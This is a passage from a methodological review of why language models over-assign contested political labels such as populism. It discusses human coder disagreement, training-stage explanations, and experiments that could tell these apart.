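If 30 percent of Conservative statements and 10 percent of Labour ones are right-wing, the model with 90 percent accuracy would report 34 and 18 percent. It over-assigns the label to both parties, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16. Uniform over-assignment therefore tends to hide differences between parties and can create them only by chance.

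GPT-4o's labels created false differences between groups in about a quarter of the relevant cases, compared with 8 percent for random guessing, which suggests that its error rates often differed between the groups. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contain a keyword, such as "Trump", with texts that don't, and the keyword may have influenced the labels. Some of the false differences may also be real but too small to reach significance in the human labels.

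The study gives mixed evidence on how much the prompt matters. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Yet the task accounted for 20.8 percent of the explained variation in risk, while the presence of examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1 percent and the prompt's level of detail for 0.01 percent. Baumann and colleagues held accuracy constant in that analysis, which hides any benefit a prompt brings by making the labels more accurate. None of this contradicts McLaren and colleagues' results. Changing the prompt can overturn a particular finding even if no type of prompt is reliably safer than another.

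Human labels protected best against false differences. When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and no model labels, such errors stayed at around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they mixed human labels with uncorrected model labels. Statistical corrections also reduced false differences, but some raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. All of these figures depend on the assumption that the human labels are correct. To justify it, Baumann and colleagues removed ambiguous texts on which annotators had disagreed, but in a contested category those may be a large share of the texts that matter.

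## Fifth explanation: the human labels are not a fixed standard

For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, six people read the same 200 German TikTok comments and answered the same two questions about each. One marked 34 percent of the comments as anti-immigrant, and another marked 15.5 percent. A model that marked 25 percent would over-assign the label by a factor of 1.6 compared with the second person and under-assign it compared with the first.

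Every excess described so far was measured against human labels, so some of it may not be model error. When the codebook doesn't settle how to label a text, the model's answer may be as defensible as the coder's. *Enhancing LLM-Based Text Classification in Political Science* (2024) gives the example of campaign advertisements, where the categories "attack" and "contrast" overlap and coders often disagree about which one applies.

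### Fourteen studies, coded again

The broadest evidence for this explanation comes from Nakamura and colleagues. They took thirteen studies from three leading political science journals and added a fourteenth they expected to be difficult. From each study they picked one concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts at random. Three doctoral students, who are also the paper's authors, labelled all 1,400 texts without discussing them. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, used the same codebooks, as did 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study.

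The students often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha among them ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. In the seven studies where they agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral-7B had an average alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models' averages with them were between 0.29 and 0.44. On the texts that crowd workers labelled, the workers' alpha with the students averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models.

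Models also tended to disagree on the same texts that people did. The researchers set aside one student at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed on it. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the student who was set aside on about 89 percent of the clear texts but only 66 percent of the others. Both the models and the crowd workers disagreed among themselves more on the texts that split the students.

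A clearer codebook reduced the disagreement in one study of advice to American presidents during Cold War crises. Student coders had to decide whether a text was mainly about the adversary's politics or about military matters. After the researchers rewrote the codebook with more explicit rules for mixed cases, alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

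The students were labelling the same texts for a second time, so practice may explain part of their improvement. It can't explain the crowd workers' improvement, because each worker was randomly assigned only one version of the codebook. Agreement among the crowd workers (alpha) was 0.05 under the old codebook and 0.36 under the new one.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and an attentive person disagree, researchers shouldn't assume the person is right. But the students had no training, practice round or discussion, and the paper acknowledges that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The models therefore had a fairly low standard to match. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also drafted the codebooks from the published articles. The students checked the drafts, but a codebook in a model's wording may be easier for models to apply.

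A further test partly answers the second objection. The researchers repeated the exercise with detailed codebooks from three other projects. On nostalgia in party manifestos, GPT-5.5's alpha with the original coders was 0.54, close to the coders' alpha of 0.56 with one another. On the Pakistan violence reports, where Mistral-7B had done badly, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.64 and 0.67 against the original labels, while the three students averaged only 0.46.

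### Climate change as a security threat

In the fourteenth study, Arias examines which countries present climate change as a security threat in speeches to the United Nations General Assembly. Scholars of international relations call this climate securitization. Nakamura and colleagues chose the study because they thought the concept was probably rare in training text, though they did not measure how rare, and because even specialists find it hard to define.

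The students agreed on 87 percent of these passages, but their alpha was only 0.43. Together, these figures imply that about 13 percent of their labels were yes. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The observed disagreement was 0.127, so the chance disagreement must be 0.127/0.57, or about 0.22. If a share p of all labels are yes, two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 0.22 when p is about 0.13.

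Many of the difficult passages are about survival. In one, a speaker for the Maldives warns that environmental damage threatens "the very survival of our people" but mentions neither conflict nor the Security Council. The first codebook listed such existential threats as borderline but didn't tell coders how to label them. A model that counted talk of survival as securitization would therefore assign the label more often than a coder who required a mention of conflict, though both would be consistent with the codebook.

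Even specialists disagreed on some labels. Two experts labelled 20 of the climate passages, and three others labelled 20 texts from a study of World Bank loans. The experts agreed 93 percent of the time on the texts where the models had agreed most, and 60 percent of the time on those where the models had disagreed most.

The researchers then wrote a stricter codebook, under which talk of survival counts only if it presents a direct threat and conveys urgency. They reviewed 200 random passages under it and still judged 24 of them, or 12 percent, to be ambiguous. For such cases they recommend reporting a range instead of a single share:

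lowest share = clear yes ÷ all texts

highest share = (clear yes + ambiguous) ÷ all texts

If the clear cases made up 13 percent, the range would run from 13 to 25 percent. A model could then apply the securitization label nearly twice as often as a cautious coder without making a demonstrable mistake. The ambiguity also affects conclusions. Nakamura and colleagues re-ran a regression from the original study on all 4,525 passages and found that different defensible labels for the ambiguous ones could reverse the sign of an estimated difference between groups of countries.

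### Equal agreement with unequal totals

None of this shows that models and people assign a label equally often. Alpha counts a disagreement the same way whether the model added a label or left one out, so agreement can be good even when the model's errors go in one direction. Suppose two people and a model label 100 texts as follows.

| Number of texts | First person | Second person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
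| 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | Yes |
| 70 | No | No | No |
| **Total labelled yes** | **20** | **20** | **30** |

The two people agree with each other on 90 texts, and the model agrees with each of them on 90. Yet the model applies the label one and a half times as often as either person does.

Correcting for chance makes the model look slightly better. The two people have an alpha of 0.69 with each other, while the model has an alpha of 0.73 with each of them. The model's extra labels bring the share of yes answers closer to half, which raises the disagreement expected by chance, so the same ten disagreements lower alpha less. The model also matches each person on only half of the ten texts that the people disagree about, but on 94 percent of the others. A model that over-assigns a label by half could therefore produce both main patterns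 that Nakamura and colleagues found.

To detect the excess, a researcher has to count the disagreements in each direction. The two people disagree on ten texts, and each applied the label to five that the other did not. The model also disagrees with each person on ten texts, but in all ten the model applied the label and the person did not. The range for ambiguous texts also limits how much ambiguity can explain. Here the correct number of labels is between 15 and 25, depending on how many of the disputed texts deserve the label, so ambiguity can account for at most five of the model's extra labels. If all ten disputed texts deserve it, each person missed five genuine cases and the model over-assigns by 20 percent instead of 50.

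This range depends on finding the ambiguous texts, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models as a guide. That could miss errors that all the models make. If thirteen models all labelled an attack on journalists as populist, the text would seem unambiguous even if the label were wrong. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), a study of privacy policies, warns that models from different developers probably share much of their training data and may therefore share weaknesses.

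Models can also disagree about texts that people find fairly easy to score. For *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat international conflicts, two master's students scored 50 pairs of texts that two models had already scored. Half were the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On that half, the students still agreed well with each other (weighted kappa 0.67), but Claude's agreement with them was only 0.24. Some drop was inevitable, because when two models give very different scores, at least one must differ from any given person. But the students' agreement with each other suggests the difficulty lay more with the models than with the texts.

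### Second opinions on disputed labels

The best check on the direction of disagreement is the TikTok study's expert, who labelled all 120 comments in the sample, not just the disputed ones. The expert marked 36 comments yes and the crowd's majority marked 38, so of their 14 disagreements, the crowd must have marked eight yes and the expert six. The expert disagreed with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 29 comments, 26 of which the model had marked yes and the expert no.

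Qwen3.5 must therefore have labelled 59 of the 120 comments anti-immigrant, about 1.6 times as many as the expert. Between them, the expert and the crowd's majority flagged 44 comments, so at least 15 of the model's labels matched neither. Outvoted workers may have flagged some of those 15, but human disagreement is unlikely to explain most of the model's excess over the expert's count.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came much closer to the human rate. It marked 21.8 percent of all 25,974 comments, and the crowd marked 21.7 percent of the 1,200 reference comments. The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers chose the 1,200 to include extra comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged in an earlier run, which would have raised the crowd's figure.

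In that earlier run, the model answered a single question about whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and it marked 30.2 percent of the pool. The researchers then replaced that question with two, first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. They did this because ten people in a pilot had barely agreed on the single question, with a kappa of 0.175. With two questions, a new group of workers reached an alpha of 0.49 on their first 200 comments. The change also seems to have removed much of the model's over-labeling. But the model's single-question prompt had also used a broader definition, which counted calls for stricter borders, so the switch to two questions may not explain the whole reduction.

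Other reviews suggest that a sizeable minority of apparent model errors are errors in the human labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had a group of models check whether texts were consistent with their sources, using 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers, who could not see either answer, then judged every case where the models disagreed with the original label. The original label was wrong in about 84 of the 182 disputes (46 percent), ranging from 28 to 62 percent across the datasets. When the models were more than 95 percent confident, they were right in over two-thirds of the disputes.

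*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) attributed a smaller share of the apparent errors to the human annotators, 13 of 31 for GPT-4o and 10 of 35 for o3-mini, another OpenAI model. *Political DEBATE* (2024) checked 400 of GPT-4o's labels on political text and disagreed with 30. It judged 16 of those to be defensible either way and 14 to be clear mistakes by the model.

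Reviews that recheck only the disputed labels, as the first two did, favour the model. If a model and an annotator make the same mistake, nobody rechecks it, so the review can lower the model's error rate but never raise it. Annotators can also wrongly apply a label as well as miss one, and correcting a wrongly applied label would make a model's excess larger.

### Do experts say yes too rarely?

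An expert who demands explicit evidence may reject cases that the codebook allows. The TikTok expert answered no for several comments, with notes such as "restrictive position, but no clear derogation". But the second question asked about negative portrayal through hostility, stereotypes, deportation rhetoric or blame for social and economic problems. A comment that calls for deportations could fit that wording without insulting anyone.

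Some of Qwen3.5's 26 extra labels may therefore follow the written question more closely than the expert did. The crowd workers used the label about as often as the expert, so they too may have read the question more narrowly than it was written. The extra labels would then come from a difference in definitions rather than from carelessness by the expert.

Experience doesn't always make coders stricter. In the work on moralizing, student assistants applied the label less often than the more experienced coders, perhaps because the students wanted explicit evidence.

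Tiredness could also lower human counts, especially on long texts. A coder who skims a speech can easily miss the one sentence that qualifies it for a label, but is much less likely to imagine one. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether six features of a text, including length, rare words and negation, predicted disagreement. Among the students, only length clearly predicted it, with more disagreement about longer texts. The link was weaker among the models and could have been due to chance.

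That fits the idea of tired coders but only weakly supports it. The researchers didn't test whether the link with length differed between students and models. More disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean more missed cases, because a longer text gives coders more material to interpret differently. Among the crowd workers, length had no clear effect on agreement with the students.

### Which annotators a model agrees with

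If the reference labels depend on who assigns them, a model's labels might match those of one social group more than others. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, using four datasets: two of comments labelled for toxicity, one of comments labelled for offensiveness, and one of emails labelled for politeness. They collected about 75,000 labels from three models, using three prompts with each, and compared them with the labels of individual annotators. The annotators' gender and education were known in all four datasets, and their race in three.

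Disagreement among the annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them. The choice of model came next, followed by the prompt. Demographic differences were small and inconsistent. The estimated probability that a model would agree more with one group than another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets.

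Brown and colleagues recognise that part of the main result is automatic. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic and two don't, no model can agree with more than three of them. The result therefore doesn't show that the same comments were difficult for the models. The finding on demographics doesn't have this weakness, since it barely changed when the researchers left annotator disagreement out of the analysis.

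For political labels, annotators' politics may matter more than their gender or education. Brown and colleagues didn't test political views, but the crowd workers who labelled the 2024 election posts used "speculation" and "hate speech" at different rates depending on their politics. A model could agree equally well with male and female annotators, or with graduates and non-graduates, and still match one political camp's sense of "extremist" better than another's.

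## Where the explanations disagree, and experiments that would decide

Over-assignment could come from the pretraining corpus or preference training, and the results so far fit both explanations. Testing a base model would help distinguish them, because it should over-assign populism if the corpus is the cause but not if preference training is. Nobody seems to have tested all five explanations together on a contested political label, but researchers have run parts of the necessary experiments on stereotypes, opinions and factual knowledge.

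The table shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest form, as if it were the only cause.

| Test | Skewed corpus | Later training | Different definitions | Set-up | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the base model | Excess present | Absent or small | Present | Present | Present |
| Rewrite the corpus to use the word strictly | Shrinks | No change | Shrinks | No change | No change |
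| Replace the word with a neutral code | Shrinks | Little change, except for words tied to harm | Shrinks if the definition is complete | Little change | No change |
| Compare many labels | Larger for common or loosely used names | Larger for harmful labels | Larger for loosely used names | Larger for rare categories | Larger where coders disagree |
| Make half the texts positive | Some remains | Some remains | Some remains | Disappears | Some remains |
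| Add "none" to a list without it | Little change | Little change | Little change | Shrinks | Little change |
| Have blind adjudicators apply the codebook | They reject the extra labels | They reject them | They reject them | They reject them | They accept many |

The corpus and definition explanations are the hardest to separate. Their predictions differ mainly for labels whose names are common but used precisely. If frequency alone matters, models should over-assign those labels too.

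### Before and after tuning

To find out when an excess appears, a researcher needs a model with public training data and checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Of the three open model families that Ceron and colleagues studied, only OLMo 3 has public data for both pretraining and later training.

The researcher would choose perhaps twenty labels, some contested (populism, extremism) and some concrete (a mention of taxes), and give every checkpoint the same expert-labelled texts in the same format. They would record each checkpoint's true-positive rate T, false-positive rate F and criterion c. If F is already high at the end of pretraining and tuning barely changes it, tuning isn't the main cause. If F jumps at one stage of tuning for contested labels but not for concrete ones, that stage is the one to investigate.

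The main obstacle is that base models follow instructions poorly. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a checkpoint study of social stereotypes, found that early checkpoints often gave no valid answer to multiple-choice questions, even with five examples in the prompt. Its main tests avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities a model gives to two versions of a sentence, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and one describing it as full of diligent people.

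A labelling study could do the same by comparing the probabilities of "This speech is populist" and "This speech is not populist" after each speech. It would also have to check that the model gives different answers to different speeches. If T and F are equal, the model can't distinguish populist speeches from others, and F shows only its bias towards one of the two sentences.

In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable through tuning. From step 2,000 onwards, the model's preferences correlated with how strongly the words in each stereotype were associated in its corpus, even after Yahia and colleagues controlled for word frequency and sentence length. These results favour the corpus explanation, at least for stereotypes.

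A second checkpoint study suggests the opposite. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 with open-ended requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", repeating each one 30 times. They counted a request as biased if the model gave the same answer more than 65 percent of the time. The share of biased requests rose from 17.8 percent in the base model to 35.8 percent after instruction tuning and 51.5 percent at the end of training.

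Most of the new biases depended on the wording, because most of the favourite answers changed when the researchers put the same request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The share of requests with a bias that persisted after this rewording rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent over all of later training. The instruction-tuned model's most robust favourites matched the base model's favourite 62 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the least robust.

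Vo and colleagues based their requests on examples in the tuning data, which may exaggerate the effect of tuning, and naming a favourite butterfly is very different from wrongly labelling a speech populist. But their method would transfer well. A researcher could ask about each speech in 30 wordings at every checkpoint. If the pattern holds for labels, an excess of positive labels that appears in nearly every wording probably dates from pretraining, and one that appears in only a few probably comes from tuning.

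### Changing how the corpus uses a word

Checkpoints show when an excess appears, but finding which texts produced it requires changing the training data. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora but dismissed it as too expensive. Continued pretraining, which Feng and colleagues used with partisan text, takes less compute because it starts from a finished base model.

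Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *State media control influences large language models* and reported the result for a contested political label. They took Llama 2 13B, whose training data included very little Chinese text, and trained it further, separately on each of three Chinese collections. The first contained government-scripted news articles. The second contained other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first on topic, year and length. The third contained general web pages of similar length. They saved a checkpoint after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and then tuned all the checkpoints on the same English instructions.

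The researchers then asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on general web pages answered that it is. The one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The one trained on other state media denied that China is an autocracy and described its system as a hybrid. Training on 6,400 scripted articles was enough to make the model's answers to 144 questions about China more favourable than the original's almost 80 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o.

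The autocracy answers are a single example, and they label a country rather than a text. Waight and colleagues also warn that models probably give more weight to the text they are trained on last, so the experiment may exaggerate how much the same articles would matter in ordinary pretraining. Still, the same base model, with the same tuning, applied a contested label or not depending on the text it was trained on.

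To adapt the design to populism, a researcher could prepare three versions of the same news articles:

- In the strict version, "populist" appears only where the codebook would allow it, and a more accurate word replaces it elsewhere.
- In the loose version, the journalists' wording stays as it was.
- In the filtered version, every passage that uses the word is gone.

After identical training and tuning, each model would label the same speeches. If loose usage causes the excess, F for populism should be highest after the loose version and lowest after the strict one, and F for unrelated labels such as "protest" shouldn't change. Comparing only the loose and filtered versions wouldn't show whether loose usage or frequency caused a gap, because filtering also makes the word rarer. The strict version also removes some uses, so a fourth version should delete the same number at random.

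Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, show how to edit a model's original training text instead of adding more. They restarted OLMo 2 from early checkpoints and replayed the next stretch of pretraining, swapping the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession. This reduced the model's tendency to do better on sentences that fit the stereotype than on sentences that didn't. Even replays with identical data gave slightly different models, so they repeated each run three to five times. For the same reason, a single pair of models would not be enough to measure a small change in F.

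### When filtering seems to have no effect

Filtering the training data can fail to remove a behavior even if the data caused it. Nadkarni and colleagues also tried to stop a model from learning facts, such as the capital of France, by replacing documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France". The model learned fewer of the targeted facts, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Suppressing the learning completely required replacing every document that mentioned either term, 17 to 44 percent of the text. Similarly, a model could learn a loose concept of populism from articles that never use the word.

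*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that models can learn from short passages inside documents, so a filter that works on whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch them. This matters for populism because most of the Guardian articles that used the word or a related form did so only once. Filtering by website wouldn't work well either. When Waight and colleagues searched an open Chinese corpus for text that closely matched state-coordinated articles, only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

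Removing a whole source changes many things at once. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but moved the two tests' race scores in opposite directions. Chance also affects narrow categories more than broad averages. Across ten models that differed only in their random starting point, the overall score on one test varied by about 4 points, while the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. Someone who trained two models and compared their F for a single label could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the corpus.

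Changing the training corpus can also affect overall accuracy. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and Song (2026) trained models of three sizes from scratch on four corpora. On all ten tests, the models did better when the vocabulary of their corpus was closer to that of the test. A model trained on fewer political articles might therefore make more errors of every kind on political speeches, which is another reason to include unrelated labels as a control.

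Later training may hide the effect of filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered discussion of AI out of a pretraining corpus and measured how often the resulting models behaved badly. After later training, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared. Those models were also trained on extra synthetic text about well-behaved AI, which may have made the filtering redundant. Even so, researchers should measure F both before and after tuning. If a strict corpus lowers F in the base model but the difference disappears after tuning, the corpus shaped the base model but doesn't explain the labels that users see.

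### Tracing a label back to its sources

Training-data attribution involves starting from a model's answer and searching for the training texts responsible. Vo and colleagues searched OLMo 3's instruction data for examples that could explain 1,590 biased answers, and checked every match by hand. They could trace only a small fraction of the answers to a particular example.

Search tools find influential documents more reliably when there is a definite fact to look for. Nadkarni and colleagues took science questions that a small OLMo model had just learned to answer, and replaced the documents that a keyword search ranked as most relevant. Accuracy on those questions fell from 90 to 48 percent. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25 percent. When they instead replaced the documents chosen by a neural search tool, accuracy fell only to 59 percent. A loose concept of populism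 is probably harder to trace than a fact about science, because it would come from thousands of slightly careless uses, each with little effect on its own.

Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, but they can test the predictions of a training-data explanation. Waight and colleagues reasoned that if Chinese state media had influenced these models, the models should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75 percent of the time for questions about China and 53 percent for other questions.

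A similar test for populism would give a commercial model the same speeches and definition in several languages. The researcher would measure how loosely the press uses the word in each language, then check whether F is higher where usage is looser. Translation and differences in the model's general ability across languages could also produce this pattern, so the test would need a concrete label for comparison. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in pretraining corpora, which suggests that a comparison across many languages is feasible.

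### The same definition under a word and a code

Halterman and Keith's tests with uninformative label names measured overall performance. A researcher studying over-assignment would make the same substitution but count false positives. One prompt would include "Populism: a text that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite", and the other would replace "Populism" with "K7". Everything else, including the answer options and the texts, would stay the same. Using several codes would guard against a model's bias toward any one of them. Running both prompts on a base model and its tuned version gives a two-by-two design.

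The false-positive rates in this table are invented.

| | Familiar word | Neutral code | Added by the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Tuned model | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The word adds 0.08 in the base model and 0.14 after tuning, so some of the excess comes from pretraining and tuning adds another 0.06. Tuning strengthened the effect of the word without making the model more likely to say yes in general, since the rate under the neutral code is still 0.12.

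Other results would support other explanations. If both prompts gave 0.12 in the base model and 0.26 after tuning, tuning would have made the model more likely to apply any label, which a general tendency to agree could explain. If using the word instead of the code added 0.14 both before and after tuning, tuning would have had no effect on this error. If the word and the code always gave the same rate, the model's associations with the word wouldn't matter, but the corpus could still be responsible, because phrases like "corrupt elite" may trigger associations from the same newspaper articles as the word "populism" does.

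The 0.12 that remains under the neutral code could reflect rules missing from the definition, faulty human labels or texts that are hard to read. If 5 percent of texts deserve the label and T is 0.90 throughout, the tuned model would apply it to 29 percent of texts under the word and 16 percent under the code. Replacing the word would remove much of the excess, but the model would still apply the label about three times as often as it should. Adding the coders' unwritten rules to the definition, under both the word and the code, would show how much of the remaining excess comes from an incomplete definition.

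The results also have to include T. A model that does not use the definition might rarely output "yes" for "K7", which would make F and T equally low. The code would then seem to have reduced the over-assignment when it had only stopped the model from labelling. This risk is particularly high with base models.

A researcher would need about 1,200 texts outside the category to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the extra 0.06 from tuning, if the errors in the four cells were independent. Using the same texts in all four cells usually reduces that number.

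Even a clear result would leave some doubt about whether the 0.06 arose because the model learned something new about populism during tuning or because it became better at using what it had learned before. One way to find out is to swap instruction data between two base models, as Itzhak and colleagues did for cognitive biases. If the 0.06 also appears when the other base model is tuned on the same instruction data, the model probably learned something new from that data. Each combination needs several runs, because Itzhak and colleagues also found that some biases were near zero in one tuning run and much stronger in another that differed only in its random seed.

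### Comparing many labels

To test whether common words get more false positives than rare ones, a researcher needs many labels, not populism alone, and a count of how often each one appears in the model's own pretraining corpus. This is practical with open models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted terms in the pretraining corpora of OLMo and GPT-J, and tested eight OLMo checkpoints to follow changes during training.

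The analysis would then estimate, across labels,

log-odds of F = a + b₁ × log(frequency) + b₂ × looseness + b₃ × harm + b₄ × disagreement

Frequency is the label's count in the corpus. To measure looseness, experts would read perhaps 200 passages that use the label and record the share of uses that don't fit the codebook's definition. Harm is how bad people think the labeled thing is, and disagreement is how often trained coders differ when they apply the label. A positive b₁ or b₂ would support the corpus explanation, though b₂ would also support the definition explanation. A positive b₃ would point to safety training, and a positive b₄ would point to the human labels.

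The experts must draw their passages from text that uses the word, because averages over a whole corpus can mislead. In the Chinese corpus, 1.64 percent of all documents matched state-coordinated media, but the figure reached 24 percent among those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Each label should also be tested on the same mixture of near-misses and unrelated texts, because F depends on how many near-misses a collection contains.

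Frequency is confounded with breadth of meaning. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* compared specific verbs, such as "whisper", with more general ones, such as "talk", and found that the general verbs were about three times as common. If the same is true of political labels, models may over-assign common labels because their everyday meanings are broad, and frequency itself may have no effect. Repeating the analysis with the gap between F under the word and F under a neutral code would help separate the two explanations, since the definition would be equally broad in both prompts.

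An older result hints that models choose labels with rare names less often. *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2023) found that zero-shot models largely ignored the label "very positive", and suggests that this is partly because words like "great" are less common than "good". But those models had to choose between label words, which yes-or-no questions don't require.

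The number of labels limits what such an analysis can find. A researcher would need about 85 labels to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and more to estimate four effects at once. Few political codebooks have that many. Combining several would supply enough labels, but differences between the projects' coders would add noise.

### Common positives and a "none" option

If rarity alone produces the excess, it should disappear when half of the texts deserve the label. A researcher who sends texts one at a time doesn't need to run this test. The model can't tell how common the label is in the collection, so T and F stay the same, and at an even split the prevalence formula reduces to

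q/π = T + F

For the opening example, the ratio is exactly 1. With the invented F of 0.26 and a T of 0.90, the ratio is 1.16, so the model over-assigns the label even when it is common. A real experiment is needed only if the prompt contains several texts, or examples that suggest how common the label is.

Testing the answer options requires new runs. The same texts and definition could go into four prompts: a yes-or-no question, a list of labels without "none", the same list with "none", and the same list with both "none" and the most likely near-miss. For populism, the near-miss might be "criticism of the media that doesn't attack an elite".

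This last prompt would show whether a model can make a distinction that it misses under the original prompt. Halterman and Keith mention a similar case from Pakistan, where a model might label a drone strike an assassination unless the prompt shows that the codebook has a separate category for drone strikes. If most false positives for populism moved to the near-miss category, that would mean the model could tell the two apart all along, but the original prompt didn't require it to.

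### Having people judge without knowing the source

Blind adjudication tests whether the extra labels are errors. Trained adjudicators would read texts without seeing the model's or the coders' labels, and could mark a text as undecidable. They should read the disputed texts and a random sample of those on which the model and the coders agreed.

In the opening example, suppose the adjudicators confirmed all 50 of the coders' labels and accepted 19 of the model's 95 extra ones. The correct number would then be 69, and the ratio of the model's count to the correct count would be 2.0, down from 2.8 when the coders' labels were the standard. If 1 percent of the 855 texts that nobody had labelled also deserved the label, the correct number would rise by about nine and the ratio would fall to 1.8, but the adjudicators would miss those nine if they checked only the disputed texts.

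Varying the adjudicators' instructions can help separate two more explanations. Half of them could apply the codebook, and the other half could use the label as they would in ordinary conversation. If the codebook group rejected the model's extra labels and the conversation group accepted them, the model would be using the everyday meaning correctly. If both groups rejected them, there would have to be another cause, such as a party name acting as a cue or a bias towards answering yes. If the codebook group accepted them, the original coders would have missed real cases.

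### Why a successful correction doesn't reveal the cause

Analysts who only want an accurate total may see no need to decide between the explanations. The correction for known error rates, π = (q − F)/(T − F), already recovers 0.05 from 0.14 in the opening example. A corpus full of loose usage, a badly chosen set of tuning examples and a missing rule about journalists could each produce an F of 0.10. The correction would work equally well for all three, so it does not show which one caused the errors.

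Other corrections have the same limitation. Waight and colleagues used a language model to judge which answers were more favourable to China, then adjusted the results with a sample of human judgements. The adjustment changed little, which is good evidence that the model's errors had not distorted the findings, but it doesn't show what caused those errors.

The cause of the false labels matters once the mix of texts changes. Suppose one model wrongly labels a random tenth of the non-populist texts as populist, while another wrongly labels every attack on journalists and no other non-populist texts. If those attacks make up a tenth of the non-populist texts, both models have an F of 0.10. An analyst then applies both to a new collection, where 5 percent of texts are still populist but attacks on journalists make up 30 percent of the rest. The first model still labels 14 percent of the texts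 as populist, and the old correction still gives 5 percent. The second labels 33 percent, and the old correction gives 29 percent.
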